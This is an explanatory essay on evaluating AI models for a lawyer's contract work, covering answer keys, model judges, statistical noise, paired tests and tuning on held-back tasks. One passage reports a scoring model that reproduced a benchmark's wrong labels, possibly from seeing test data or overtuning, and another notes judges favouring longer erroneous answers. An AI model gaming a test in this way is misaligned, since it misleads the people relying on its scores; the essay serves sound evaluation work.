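The objections to a model-written answer key depend on the lawyer having something better to use. An expert could write the key instead, but experts make mistakes, disagree with each other and cost a lot. On some tasks, they also do worse than a leading model. If a model gets 83 questions out of 100 right and the available expert gets 36, it seems odd to have the expert write the key.

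### A test that most doctors failed

Those two figures come from a real study, Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (October 2026), which announced results for MAI-DxO, a system in which a language model plays a panel of doctors. The system worked through simulated versions of very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* by asking questions and ordering tests. It diagnosed 83% of them correctly, compared with 36% for generalist physicians who could consult reference materials. On more typical emergency cases, the figures were 80% and 47%.

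If Microsoft had used one such doctor's diagnoses as the answer key, MAI-DxO could have scored at most 53%. To reach that score, it would have had to match the doctor's 36 correct diagnoses and repeat the doctor's mistakes on the 17 cases that MAI-DxO got wrong. A key written by MAI-DxO would have been wrong on only those 17 cases.

Microsoft used neither. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier version of the study, in which the key was the final diagnosis the journal had published for each of 304 cases. The cases come from clinicopathological conferences, where a doctor reasons through a case in front of colleagues and a pathologist then usually presents the test result or tissue sample that settles the diagnosis. So the key is normally a confirmed diagnosis rather than one doctor's opinion, though the evidence is probably stronger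 for some cases than for others.

In one case, a patient in hospital for alcohol withdrawal had drunk hand sanitiser. OpenAI's o3, working alone, suspected an antibiotic, ordered a brain scan and got the diagnosis wrong. MAI-DxO asked about hand sanitiser, the patient admitted drinking it, and a laboratory test supported the diagnosis. If o3's answer had been the key, the correct diagnosis would have been marked wrong.

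The emergency cases may have a weaker answer key, because a diagnosis in emergency department records may be only what the doctors believed when the patient left. The cases come from MIMIC-IV-ED, a database of such records from America, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *微软推出AI医疗诊断系统* (2026).

Models still did much of the work in the earlier version. One answered questions about the patient and made up plausible results for tests that the published case didn't mention. Physicians reviewed 508 of its replies and found eight that might be problematic, none of which gave away the diagnosis. Another model judged whether each answer matched the published diagnosis, using a rubric that physicians had written. Its agreement with physicians (Cohen's kappa) was 0.70 on MAI-DxO's answers and 0.87 on the doctors' answers. The lawyer could divide the work the same way, letting models write background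 material and mark answers but not decide what is correct.

The study is strong evidence that a model can beat whichever expert is available. It is weaker evidence that a model can beat the best experts, because hospitals would normally send such cases to specialists, and Microsoft didn't test any. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) also notes that the simulation did not establish patient outcomes. A score of 83% means 17 mistakes in 100, nearly as many as the 20 that reversed the ranking in the 100-contract example.

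### How reliable are human answers?

In *How to Evaluate AI that's Smarter than Us*, the writer and engineer Chip Huyen argues against relying on experts because they are often too expensive, too slow or unavailable, which is why people turned to AI in the first place. She adds that once models outperform experts at a task, the experts are no longer the gold standard for it.

Experts also disagree a lot. In *Agreement Is Not Validity* (Cohn, Fonteles and colleagues, 2026), a study of online mathematics lessons, two researchers classified why pupils had given wrong answers, for example because they had slipped in the arithmetic or misunderstood the idea. The researchers had already labelled hundreds of examples using these categories, but they still disagreed on 29 of 100 answers. Their kappa was 0.588, almost exactly the figure for PRBench's two experts.

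*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compared each human rater with the average of the other raters on six sets of essays, dialogues and answers to everyday questions. A rater chose the same level as the others between 51% and 73% of the time. On four of the six sets, a group of model judges agreed with the human labels more closely, on average, than the raters agreed with each other. The comparison slightly favours the models, because the labels used to test them averaged one more rating than the labels used to test each human rater.

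But agreement with people doesn't always mean good judgement. On one of those sets, the judges matched the human label on 65% to 72% of the ratings. A rule based only on whether ChatGPT or a Reddit user wrote the answer matched it on 68%.

Published answer keys also contain many mistakes, as the faulty tests in SWE-bench Verified showed. In their audit of seven benchmarks, Land and Bikel flagged 874 questions as suspicious. GPT-5.4 classified 81% of these as mislabelled or too subjective to have one best answer, along with 3% of the questions they hadn't flagged. Together, these make up about one question in fifteen. That figure relies on a model's judgement, and some of the labels came from mechanical rules or older model judges rather than people, including one judge that preferred an answer claiming that women are expected to take the lead in Japanese business meetings.

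Human keys are often bad, and a model's key may well contain fewer mistakes, but the number of mistakes isn't all that matters for ranking models. In the contract example, model A was right on 79 contracts and scored 96 against a model-written key that was right on 80. Model B was right on 90 and scored only 78. Suppose a tired lawyer writes a key that is right on only 60, and the lawyer's mistakes are unrelated to the models'. A will then score about 47 and B about 54. Both scores are far too low, but this less accurate key correctly puts B ahead, because neither model gains by repeating the key's mistakes.

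This is the best reason to prefer human answers, and it holds even when the model is more accurate. But it depends on the human making different mistakes from the models. A badly drafted clause that misleads the lawyer may mislead model A in the same way. The lawyer also can't use such a key to tell whether B is good enough to trust, since a score of 54 is almost no guide to a true accuracy of 90%.

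### What should a reference answer rest on?

It often matters less who wrote an answer than what would have exposed a mistake in it. Several kinds of support can do this:

| What supports the answer | Example | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A later result | A tissue sample confirms a diagnosis | Cases that never reached a clear result are missing |
| A proof or a running test | A program gives the right output | The test may check the wrong thing |
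| A source document | A contract states a notice period of 60 days | The document may be out of date |
| Experts who answer separately and then settle their differences | Two lawyers choose which clauses to contest | Both may have the same professional habits |
| An expert's check of a model's answer | A lawyer corrects a draft memo | The lawyer may not notice what the draft leaves out |

Huyen recommends testing whether the model's output works where possible. If a model writes a function to find the largest number that divides both 15 and 20, a tester can run it and check that it returns 5. If the model schedules computing jobs to save energy, the tester can measure how much energy the schedule saves. She adds that a final result can be easier to judge than a single step. For example, it is easier to see who won a chess game than to judge how good the twentieth move was.

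It makes little difference whether a model wrote an answer if a result, a test or a document can confirm it. More of the lawyer's work can be checked this way than it might seem. A model can list every notice period in the hospital contract with its clause number, and an assistant can look each one up. But nobody can look up whether clause 14 is worth a quarrel with the client's biggest customer. The eventual outcome isn't a reliable check either, because it depends partly on the hospital group's mood, so that part of the key needs experts.

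Cohn and colleagues show a good way to settle disagreements between experts. Their two raters labelled all 100 answers separately and wrote down their reasons. They then discussed the 29 disputed answers, using the transcripts and the written definitions but without seeing any model's labels. The discussion took about 90 minutes. For a firm with a few dozen tasks, getting a second opinion on each one is probably the largest expense, and the discussion afterwards adds little to it.

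### Checking a draft

Checking an answer can take much less work than finding it. Finding two numbers that multiply to 8,051 by hand takes a while, but checking that 83 × 97 does takes only a moment. The lawyer might need an hour to find a right to cancel hidden in the definitions of a long contract, but only two minutes to read the exact definition if a model's draft cites it. Krumdick and colleagues' experiment also supports using checked drafts. Judges did nearly as well with GPT-4o answers that people had confirmed as with human-written ones (kappa of 0.61 against 0.69).

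This works for what the draft contains, but not for what it leaves out. A draft memo that calls clause 14 standard wording but never mentions the sale contains no false statement for the lawyer to catch. To be sure that the contract has no second right to cancel, the lawyer has to read the whole contract, which is the work the draft was meant to save. Huyen similarly points out that a gibberish book summary is easy to reject, but to check a coherent one you may have to read the book.

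A fluent draft may also bias the person checking it. After eighty good drafts, a lawyer is likely to read the next one less carefully, and a well-argued memo can make its conclusion seem like the only sensible one. Huyen cites indirect evidence from 2023 experiments in which model judges preferred longer answers with factual errors to shorter correct ones. People also favoured longer answers, but much less. The judges were comparing finished answers, so the experiments don't show how often an expert approves a bad draft.

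The lawyer can measure this. Suppose there are 100 drafts. The lawyer picks 20 at random and writes a short answer before opening each one. If these answers differ in substance from 6 of the 20 drafts, but the lawyer corrects only 2 of the other 80, the checking isn't working. A colleague could also plant mistakes in ten drafts and count how many the lawyer finds.

When the task is simple, checking a random sample in this way can support a very large number of labels. *BERT-as-a-Judge* (Gisserot-Boukhlef, Boizard and colleagues, 2026) used a model to label about a million answers as right or wrong for training a small grading program. Eleven people independently made 3,212 judgements on a sample of these answers and agreed with the model 97.5% of the time. Because the model was given the correct answer and only had to decide whether another answer matched it, this is good evidence that a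 model can apply an answer key, but it doesn't show that a model can write one.

### Can a panel of models replace the labels?

Combining many models might cancel out the mistakes of any one of them. *CoEval* (Apartsin and Aperstein, 2026) takes this idea furthest, with a system that needs no human labels. A pool of models writes the questions, answers them and grades the answers. The system gives more weight to judges that agree with the other judges, and to questions on which the answering models' scores differ most.

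It did well in some tests. On 191 science questions with known answers, the grades had a correlation of 0.86 with whether the answers were correct. In a test with 13 candidate models, the ranking from the weighted scores had a correlation of 0.95 with the correct ranking, compared with 0.88 for a plain average of the judges' scores.

These were easy conditions, though. Each question had a definite answer and came from a public dataset, so the judges may already have known the answer. The 191 questions were used to test only three candidates, all small or old. The 13 candidates ranged from GPT-4o down to a one-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.2, and models that far apart are easy to rank. On summaries, which are closer to the lawyer's memos, the correlation was only 0.23. This may be partly due to the measure used for comparison, which automatically scores how closely a summary resembles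 a reference.

The weighting handles careless judges well. When Apartsin and Aperstein added six judges that scored at random to a panel of four, the results were barely worse, because random scores don't match any other judge's and so get little weight. But when five bad judges shared the same error on a panel with four good ones, the five agreed with each other, got all the weight, and reversed the ranking.

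The same thing could happen with the hospital contract. If three of five judges overlook the founders' planned sale, they will agree that clause 14 is harmless. The two that noticed the sale will look unreliable and lose influence.

Two later studies suggest that choosing judges from different companies, as Apartsin and Aperstein propose, is less likely to prevent shared errors than they think. Cohn and colleagues had one model each from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic sort the pupils' mistakes. The models' agreement with each other (kappa) was between 0.755 and 0.781, but their agreement with the settled human labels was only 0.524 to 0.597. A majority vote of the three scored 0.568, lower than the best single model.

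All three models tended to decide that a pupil had misunderstood the mathematics, even when there was too little evidence to tell. In one case, a pupil had done two steps correctly before the recording became unclear. The human raters declined to give a diagnosis, but all three models diagnosed a misunderstanding. Overall, the raters declined in 21 cases out of 100, while each model declined in only 9 or 10.

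The human labels in this study are open to doubt. The same two people who had disagreed on 29 answers also settled those disagreements, and the models agreed with the settled labels about as well as the two people had first agreed with each other. But this doesn't justify relying on the panel of models, because even if the humans were wrong in many of these cases, the models' agreement with each other couldn't have revealed it.

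Rao and Callison-Burch tested whether judges of a different design would make different mistakes. They compared ordinary language models with two "decision models", Jev and Perplexity's Decider, which return only a probability for each permitted answer. When Jev was most confident and wrong, the language models gave the same wrong answer 96% of the time, compared with about 50% if the errors had been independent. For Decider, the figures were 86.5% and 48%. Some of these "errors" may come from human rating habits that weren't in the judges' instructions, since most of the judges were stricter than the human raters. That would be just as bad for the lawyer, because a panel has no access to a firm's unwritten preferences.

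A standard formula shows how quickly shared errors reduce the value of extra judges. If every pair of judges has errors with a correlation of ρ, then the average of n judges is about as precise as the average of this many independent ones:

n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ)

If the judges' errors have a correlation of 0.5, five judges are equivalent to about 1.7 independent ones, and a hundred are equivalent to just under two. This calculation covers only random error. If all the judges are too lenient by the same amount, adding more won't correct that bias.

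A panel of models is still useful for deciding what to check first. If three models give three different answers to a question, at least two of them are wrong or the question is ambiguous, so the lawyer should look at it. The lawyer should also check a few questions where all three agree, because they may have made the same mistake.

### Correcting many model labels with a few human ones

A more modest plan is to let a model grade everything, have an expert grade a random sample, and use the sample to correct the total. Statisticians call this prediction-powered inference. In its simplest form:

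corrected score = model judge's average on all answers + average of (expert's grade − judge's grade) on the sample

Suppose a model has answered 1,000 routine contract questions, and a judge passes 80% of the answers. The lawyer grades 100 of them, chosen at random. The judge passed 81 of these 100 but the lawyer passes only 72, so the judge's pass rate is about 9 points too high. The corrected score is 80 − 9, or 71%.

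The lawyer could have ignored the judge and reported 72%, with a standard error of about 4.5 points. If the judge wrongly passed 11 answers in the sample and wrongly failed 2, the standard error of the corrected score is about 3.7 points. The lawyer would have had to grade about 146 answers instead of 100 to get that precision without the judge, so the judge's 1,000 grades saved nearly a third of the work.

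The method works even if the judge is badly biased, because the sample measures the bias. It fails if the lawyer picks the sample by hand or is swayed by seeing the judge's verdicts first. It also can't fix the lawyer's mistakes, since it treats the lawyer's grades as correct.

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) proved in *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier* that if the judge is no more accurate than the model it grades, no correction of this kind can reduce the number of human labels needed by more than half. In a simple case, suppose that every answer is either right or wrong, the lawyer's sample is random, and the judge's grades are free and unlimited. If the candidate answers correctly with probability p (more than one half) and the judge's verdicts are correct equally often, the lawyer still needs at least 1/(2p) of the original labels. If p is 80%, that is at least 62.5 labels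 instead of 100. The reduction approaches half only as p approaches 100%.

In the example, the judge was right on 87 answers in 100 and the candidate on only 72, so this limit didn't apply, but the saving was still less than a third. The limit matters most for people testing the newest models, because they may have no stronger model to use as a judge. But a judge can grade more accurately than the candidate answers, especially if it has a verified reference answer. A good human key for a few dozen tasks therefore also makes the judge's cheap grades more useful, because the judge can use that key to grade as many models and repeated runs as the lawyer likes.

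### Using models to find mistakes in the key

The lawyer can also write the key first and then ask models where it might be wrong. Land and Bikel's statistical check needs far more models than a law firm has, but they also tried simply ranking the questions by how often the ten strongest models' answers differed from the key. GPT-5.4 classified 91.5% of the top 200 questions as mislabelled, compared with 95% for the full method.

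So a firm could run four or five leading models on its tasks and reread every question on which most of them reject the reference answer, especially if they all prefer the same alternative. The lawyer should then decide whether the reference answer is wrong, rather than follow the majority. On the hospital contract, most models may reject the reference answer because they missed the sale, and the test would lose one of its best questions if the lawyer changed the key to match them. Land and Bikel were also cautious about difficult material. When scoring their method, they treated every answer in GPQA Diamond's key as correct, because experts had written the questions and judging them required expert knowledge.

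An audit like this tends to favour the models that take part in it, because it finds the questions where the key wrongly lowers their scores but not those where it wrongly raises them. If the lawyer corrects only the questions the audit finds, those models' scores will rise even if their original scores were fair overall. The lawyer can reduce this problem by also rereading a random selection of the other questions, or by auditing with models that aren't on the shortlist.

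Known mistakes in an answer key can help reveal whether a model has seen it. Land and Bikel found that one highly ranked model, built to score answers by how much people would like them, agreed with the wrong labels 78% of the time, compared with 38% for similar models. It may have seen the test data, or its developers may have tuned it too closely to the benchmark. If a candidate keeps reproducing the odd mistakes in a lawyer's private key, the lawyer should ask whether the key has leaked.

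These audits work best on keys that people wrote. If the lawyer writes the key and overlooks a definition on the contract's last page, but five models all cite it, the lawyer will see the mistake in the results. If a model wrote the key, the five may make the same mistake, and nobody will have a reason to recheck the contract.

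## How are two models or two setups compared on a few dozen tasks?

Suppose the lawyer has 40 tasks with a checked answer key. Model A passes 29 of them, and model B, which the firm already uses, passes 22. Model A may still be no better, because two equally good models will sometimes end up seven tasks apart by luck.

More tasks would reduce the effect of luck, but good tasks are expensive. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) gives the example of CUAD, a set of 510 contracts labelled by law students and checked by experienced attorneys, which cost an estimated $2 million, or nearly $4,000 per contract. According to the paper, this expense is why specialised tests often have only tens to hundreds of tasks. A lawyer may also not see many more than 40 really hard contracts in several years.

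A score from 40 tasks is a rough estimate. A passed 29, which gives a 95% confidence interval of 57% to 84% (Wilson's method). Rare failures are even harder to measure. If A never reveals the client's private plans in 40 tasks, it might still do so in up to about 7% of similar ones. Small tests are better for detecting large gaps and discovering kinds of failure, since one memo that tells the hospital group about the planned sale proves that the model can make this mistake.

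### Luck in the tasks and luck in the answers

*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) separates two sources of random variation in test scores. "Data noise" comes from which tasks happened to be in the test. With 40 different contracts in the log, both models would have scored differently. "Prediction noise" comes from the model, which may answer the same request well on one run and badly on the next.

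Prediction noise alone can produce an apparent winner. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) describes a comparison of two configurations of a coding agent on five tasks. One led by 0.054 on average, entirely because of a 0.300 gap on one task. After three runs of each configuration, the average lead was 0.0035, and both scored 0.800 on that task every time.

Scores also vary between identical runs on larger tests. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) ran 12 combinations of model, agent software and settings ten times each on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. The best and worst runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, depending on the combination. Setting the temperature to 0, which should make a model always choose its most likely next word, did not remove the variation. The standard deviation between runs was often around 1.5 points.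 On 40 tasks of the same kind, it would be about 5.3 points, or two tasks.

In *WatchPoint* (2026), 113 of 980 coding tasks switched between pass and fail across two runs that should have been identical. At that rate, the lawyer could expect four or five disagreements in 40 tasks when comparing model A with itself. Some newer models vary less between runs. *EvoWeb* (2026) reports that, across three runs on 32 web applications, the overall grade had a standard deviation of 0.004 for Claude Fable 5 but about 0.025 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.8. The grades of the last two differed by only 0.001, which is too small to show which model was better.

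### What repeated runs fix

Running each task several times and averaging the results reduces prediction noise but not data noise. With N tasks and K runs of each, the standard error of a score is

√((D + P/K)/N)

D is how much the tasks' true pass rates vary, and P is the average variance between runs of the same task. Suppose a model passes half the tasks 90% of the time and the other half 30% of the time. Its true average is 60%, D is 0.09 and P is 0.15:

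| Test | Standard error of the score |
|---|---|
| 40 tasks, 1 run each | 7.7 points |
| 40 tasks, 3 runs each | 5.9 points |
| 40 tasks, 10 runs each | 5.1 points |
| 40 tasks, unlimited runs | 4.7 points |
| 120 tasks, 1 run each | 4.5 points |

Tripling the number of tasks improves the comparison more than any number of repeat runs. But a repeat run needs only computing and grading, while a new task takes hours of the lawyer's time, so running each task three times is usually worthwhile. Jarmak treats three runs as the workable minimum.

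Counting 40 tasks run three times each as 120 separate results understates the standard error, giving 4.5 points instead of 5.9. The lawyer should average each task's runs and count the average as one result. Ten questions about one hospital contract are not ten independent tasks either. Miller (2024) suggested a correction for such clusters in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, but Bowyer and colleagues found in simulations that it is unreliable on small tests.

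Repeats help more when two models are compared on the same tasks. The same tasks tend to be hard for models of similar ability, so much of the data noise cancels out when you compare results task by task. Wang found that most of the remaining noise was usually prediction noise, which repeats reduce. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, the gap between two typical models had to be about 11 points to be significant if each had one run and the analysis ignored the pairing. With paired results and many runs, 2 to 4 points were enough. These findings come from questions with definite answers, so they may not hold for memos.

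Repeated runs also show how consistent a model is. In *ORAgentBench* (2026), an agent using DeepSeek V4 Pro attempted a group of 32 tasks three times. It solved 18 of them at least once, but only 7 every time. The 18 matters to someone who can easily check an answer and try again, while a lawyer who will rely on the first memo has more reason to look at the 7.

### Nine wins against two

Suppose a model passes a task if at least two of its three runs pass. The 40 results are:

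| | B passes | B fails |
|---|---|---|
| A passes | 20 | 9 |
| A fails | 2 | 9 |

Only the 11 disagreements help to show which model is better. If the models were equally good, each disagreement would be like a fair coin toss, and the chance of at least nine heads in 11 tosses is (55 + 11 + 1)/2,048, or 3.3%. The exact two-sided sign test doubles this because B could have had the large lead instead, which gives a p-value of about 0.065. That is slightly above 0.05, the conventional cutoff for statistical significance.

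Under the usual normal approximation, the same results count as significant. Each task scores +1 if only A passes, −1 if only B passes and 0 otherwise. The average score is 0.175 with a standard error of 0.078, which puts it 2.24 standard errors above zero and gives a p of about 0.025.

Most of the difference between the exact test and the normal approximation arises because disagreements come in whole numbers. With 11 of them, a 9–2 split gives an exact p of 0.065 and a 10–1 split gives 0.012, with no possible value in between. The exact p-value includes the full probability of a 9–2 split, while a smooth curve in effect includes about half of it. The normal approximation also estimates the noise from the lopsided results, which gives a standard error of 0.078. If the models were equal, 11 disagreements would imply 0.083.

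| Method | p-value |
|---|---|
| Exact sign test | 0.065 |
| Mid-p test, which counts half the probability of a 9–2 split | 0.039 |
| Normal approximation, assuming equal models | 0.035 |
| Normal approximation, with noise estimated from the results | 0.025 |

Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013), in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, compared tests of this kind and prefer the mid-p test for small and moderate samples. They describe exact methods as too cautious and say that normal approximations often exceed their stated rate of false alarms. Bowyer and colleagues likewise found that normal-approximation error bars were too narrow on small tests, including paired ones. If a model passes 20 tasks out of 20, the normal approximation gives an error bar of zero width, as if the model could never fail, while Wilson's method gives a range of 84% to 100%.

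For comparisons, Bowyer and colleagues recommend Bayesian methods, which can give the probability that one model is better. In a simple version, the lawyer starts by assuming that A's true share of the disagreements is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. After a 9–2 split, the probability that A's share is above half is about 98%. That is probably too high for two leading models, which are more likely to be nearly equal than far apart.

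The split is moderately good evidence for A under all these methods, and the choice of method shouldn't decide which model the firm buys. One more disagreement would change the exact p-value to 0.039 if A won it, or to 0.146 if B did.

### How many more tasks would settle it?

If the lawyer adds 40 tasks and the new results have the same proportions, the disagreements will split 18–4 and the exact p will be 0.004. If the new disagreements split 5–6, the total will be 14–8 and p will be 0.29. The lawyer should fix the number of new tasks in advance, because testing after 40 tasks and again after 80, and stopping once p is below 0.05, raises the chance of a false alarm from 5% to about 8%.

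*Where Do Reported Long-Video QA Gains Come From?* (2026) gives a planning formula for the smallest true gap that a paired test will detect 80% of the time:

2.8 × √(share of tasks on which the models disagree / number of tasks)

In the example, the share is 11/40, so 40 tasks can reliably detect only gaps of about 23 points or more. Detecting a 10-point gap would take about 216 tasks, and a 5-point gap about 860. The formula is another normal approximation, but it is accurate enough to show when a planned test has far too few tasks.

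Two models must also disagree on at least six tasks for the difference to be significant at the 0.05 level. Five disagreements that all favour one model give an exact p of 0.0625, and six give 0.031. A change that helps only three tasks can therefore never reach significance, even if it harms none. *Consistency Is Not Correction* (2026) calculates that a 60-task test would have only about an 8% chance of detecting a change that fixed 5% of tasks, and that an 80% chance would require 157 tasks. In *How Should Agents Read Demonstrations?* (2026), one way of presenting a demonstration to an agent beat the baseline 6–0 on 43 tasks. On a second set of 42 tasks, none of the alternatives differed significantly from the baseline.

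### Changing one thing at a time

The same arithmetic applies to two setups of one model. If the lawyer adds an instruction to read the definitions first and also raises the reasoning effort, a better score won't show which change helped. The lawyer can find out by testing each change separately, or by removing one from the combined setup and running the tasks again.

Everything except what is being compared has to stay the same, including the tasks, model version, tools, harness and grader. A provider may update a model without changing its name, so it is safest to run the old and new setups in the same few days and record the dates. *Evolve Where It Matters* (2026) couldn't compare its scores with those of two earlier studies that used the same benchmark, because the benchmark's makers had replaced some tasks and edited others. A reviewer of one of Jarmak's experiments found that one setup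 would have received altered files under the same task name, so the results were not really paired.

The lawyer should record cost and time as well as passes. In one of Jarmak's tests, a plain agent beat one with extra search tools on both score and score per dollar. If a new setup makes three attempts and picks the best, the comparison is fair only if the old setup also gets three attempts.

Small tools can keep these records in order. *smevals* (Willison, 2026) describes one that stores tasks, configurations, runs and grades separately, so a user who revises the rubric can regrade old answers without paying for new ones.

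### Do skill files and AGENTS.md files help?

Skills are a popular way of adding instructions to an agent. A skill is a folder of instructions for one kind of job, sometimes with scripts and examples. *SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 combinations of model and harness on 87 tasks, with and without human-written skills, and aimed for three runs of each. With skills, the average pass rate rose from 33.9% to 50.5%. All 18 combinations improved, by 4.1 to 25.7 percentage points, but results got worse on 13 of the 87 tasks.

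Short and medium-length skills raised pass rates by 19 to 21.5 points, while the most comprehensive skills raised them by only 0.7 points. When three of the agents wrote their own skills before starting, they scored 8 to 11.5 points lower than with no skills.

The average gain probably overstates what a typical user would get. Reviewers rejected tasks that showed no measurable difference between the conditions, so the benchmark contains too many tasks on which skills matter. This selection affects the average gain more than the comparisons between models.

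Those comparisons suggest testing models in the setup you plan to use. In the same harness, Gemini 3.5 Flash beat Kimi K2.6 41.1% to 33.4% without skills, but Kimi won 54.0% to 48.2% with them. A firm that chose a model before writing its skills could have picked the wrong one.

AGENTS.md files are a different kind of instruction, describing a whole software project to a coding agent, including its layout, tools and conventions. *Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) ran four agents once on each of 138 new tasks from projects that had such files and 300 older SWE-bench tasks from projects that didn't.

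| File | Tasks | Change in success rate | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written by a model | 300 SWE-bench tasks | −0.5 points | 0.87 |
| Written by a model | 138 new tasks | −2 points | 0.37 |
| Written by the developers | 138 new tasks | +2.4 points | 0.21 |

None of these changes was significant, but the model-written files raised costs by 20% to 23%. The agents did follow the instructions. For example, they used a tool called uv an average of 1.6 times per task when the file mentioned it, and almost never otherwise.

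Khatri (2026), in *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?*, ran a test closer in size to the lawyer's. Claude Code attempted 15 tasks and Codex 17, three times in each of three setups: with no project file, with the whole file, and with a set of notes to consult when needed. In that order, Claude Code passed 53.3%, 55.6% and 55.6% of its runs, and Codex passed 58.8%, 56.9% and 52.9%. On most tasks, an agent either passed every run or failed every run across all three setups. Both agents attempted 15 of the tasks, and on six of those only one agent had a mix of passes and failures, so a task that is useful for testing one agent's setup may be useless for testing the other's.

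Khatri's result is weak evidence that the files make no difference, because the test was small. By Khatri's simulation, the test would have detected a true 15-point effect only 13% of the time, and detecting a 10-point effect reliably would take 120 to 200 tasks. In the same simulation, going from three runs to ten raised the detection rate for the 15-point effect from 13% to 58%, although Khatri says extra runs barely help.

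Recording the time revealed a plausible benefit that pass rates would miss. One project's file warned that its full set of tests took over 20 minutes. With the file, Claude Code ran the full set less often and finished about 24% sooner. This result comes from only five tasks, and Khatri noticed the pattern afterwards.

The skills and the project files probably had different effects because a skill supplies a procedure the model may not know, while an agent can learn a project's layout by looking through the project itself. The way SkillsBench selected its tasks may also explain part of the difference. For the lawyer, a short procedure for finding rights to cancel looks more promising than a general description of the firm, but it still needs testing.

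### Reporting the best of many setups

Suppose the lawyer tries ten versions of the instructions that are all equally good. If the model behaves as in the earlier example, each version will pass 24 of the 40 tasks on average. But if the lawyer runs each version once, the best score will typically be about 28, and reporting that score will overstate the setup's pass rate by nearly ten percentage points.

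Significance tests have the same problem. With ten independent comparisons between equally good setups, the chance that at least one gives a p below 0.05 can reach 40%. The 6–0 result for the agent demonstrations came from a study with four alternatives to the baseline and two sets of tasks, so its p of 0.031 is weaker evidence than it would be if the study had made only one comparison.

The lawyer can fix this by using the ten scores only to choose a candidate, then running the winner and the old setup again on held-back tasks and reporting only those results. New runs on the same 40 tasks would remove the luck in the answers, but the winner's lead might still come from those particular tasks. The lawyer should also say how many versions they tried.

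### Tuning to the same tasks

Held-back tasks also show when the instructions suit only the working set. Suppose the lawyer reads each failure and adds a rule that fixes it, such as "check whether a change of owner allows cancellation". After several rounds, passes on 20 working tasks rise from 11 to 17. Running them again will confirm the gain, because the instructions really are better for those contracts. But on 20 held-back tasks, passes rise only from 12 to 13. Although 20 tasks are too few to measure the real improvement precisely, the lawyer shouldn't expect close to six more passes in every 20 new contracts.

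If the lawyer changes the instructions after reading a failure on a held-back task, that task belongs in the working set, and a new one should replace it. Contracts that arrive after the last change are the best replacements, since nobody could have tuned the instructions to them. The guide on hamel.dev warns against aiming for a 100% pass rate and says that 70% may indicate a more meaningful test.

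Another check is to write close variants of a familiar task. Willison's informal test, which asks models to draw a pelican riding a bicycle, had become so well known that people wondered whether AI companies were training for it. His *46 posts tagged “evals”* describes how Dylan Castillo checked this by asking seven models to draw eight animals on six vehicles, three times each. Castillo found no evidence that any model was unusually good at the pelican on the bicycle. The lawyer could similarly move the right to cancel from clause 14 to a schedule and change the event that triggers it. If the tuned instructions work only on the original version, they are too specific.

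### When is a small test enough to switch?

If the lawyer has to choose between two new models that cost the same, the 9–2 result is enough to choose A, even though its p-value of 0.065 is above the usual 0.05 threshold. The lawyer should still read the two tasks that only B passed. If A revealed the planned sale in one of them, that failure may matter more than the nine wins.

Replacing a model the firm already uses requires stronger evidence, because the firm has to pay for the change and staff have to learn a new tool. Jarmak recommends deciding on the smallest worthwhile improvement before the test. Suppose switching to A is worth the trouble only if its pass rate is at least 10 points higher than B's. The normal approximation gives a range of 2 to 33 points for A's true lead, which is probably too narrow. A is probably better, but the lawyer can't yet tell whether its lead is large enough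 to justify switching.

In that case, the lawyer has good reason to collect more tasks, or to try A on new contracts for a month while keeping B as the default. The same is true if most of A's wins come from one client's contracts, or if A's lead shrinks to a task or two when the lawyer runs everything again. If the planning formula calls for 200 more tasks and the firm sees 15 hard contracts a year, collecting them would take more than 13 years, so the lawyer can reasonably choose on price or speed instead.
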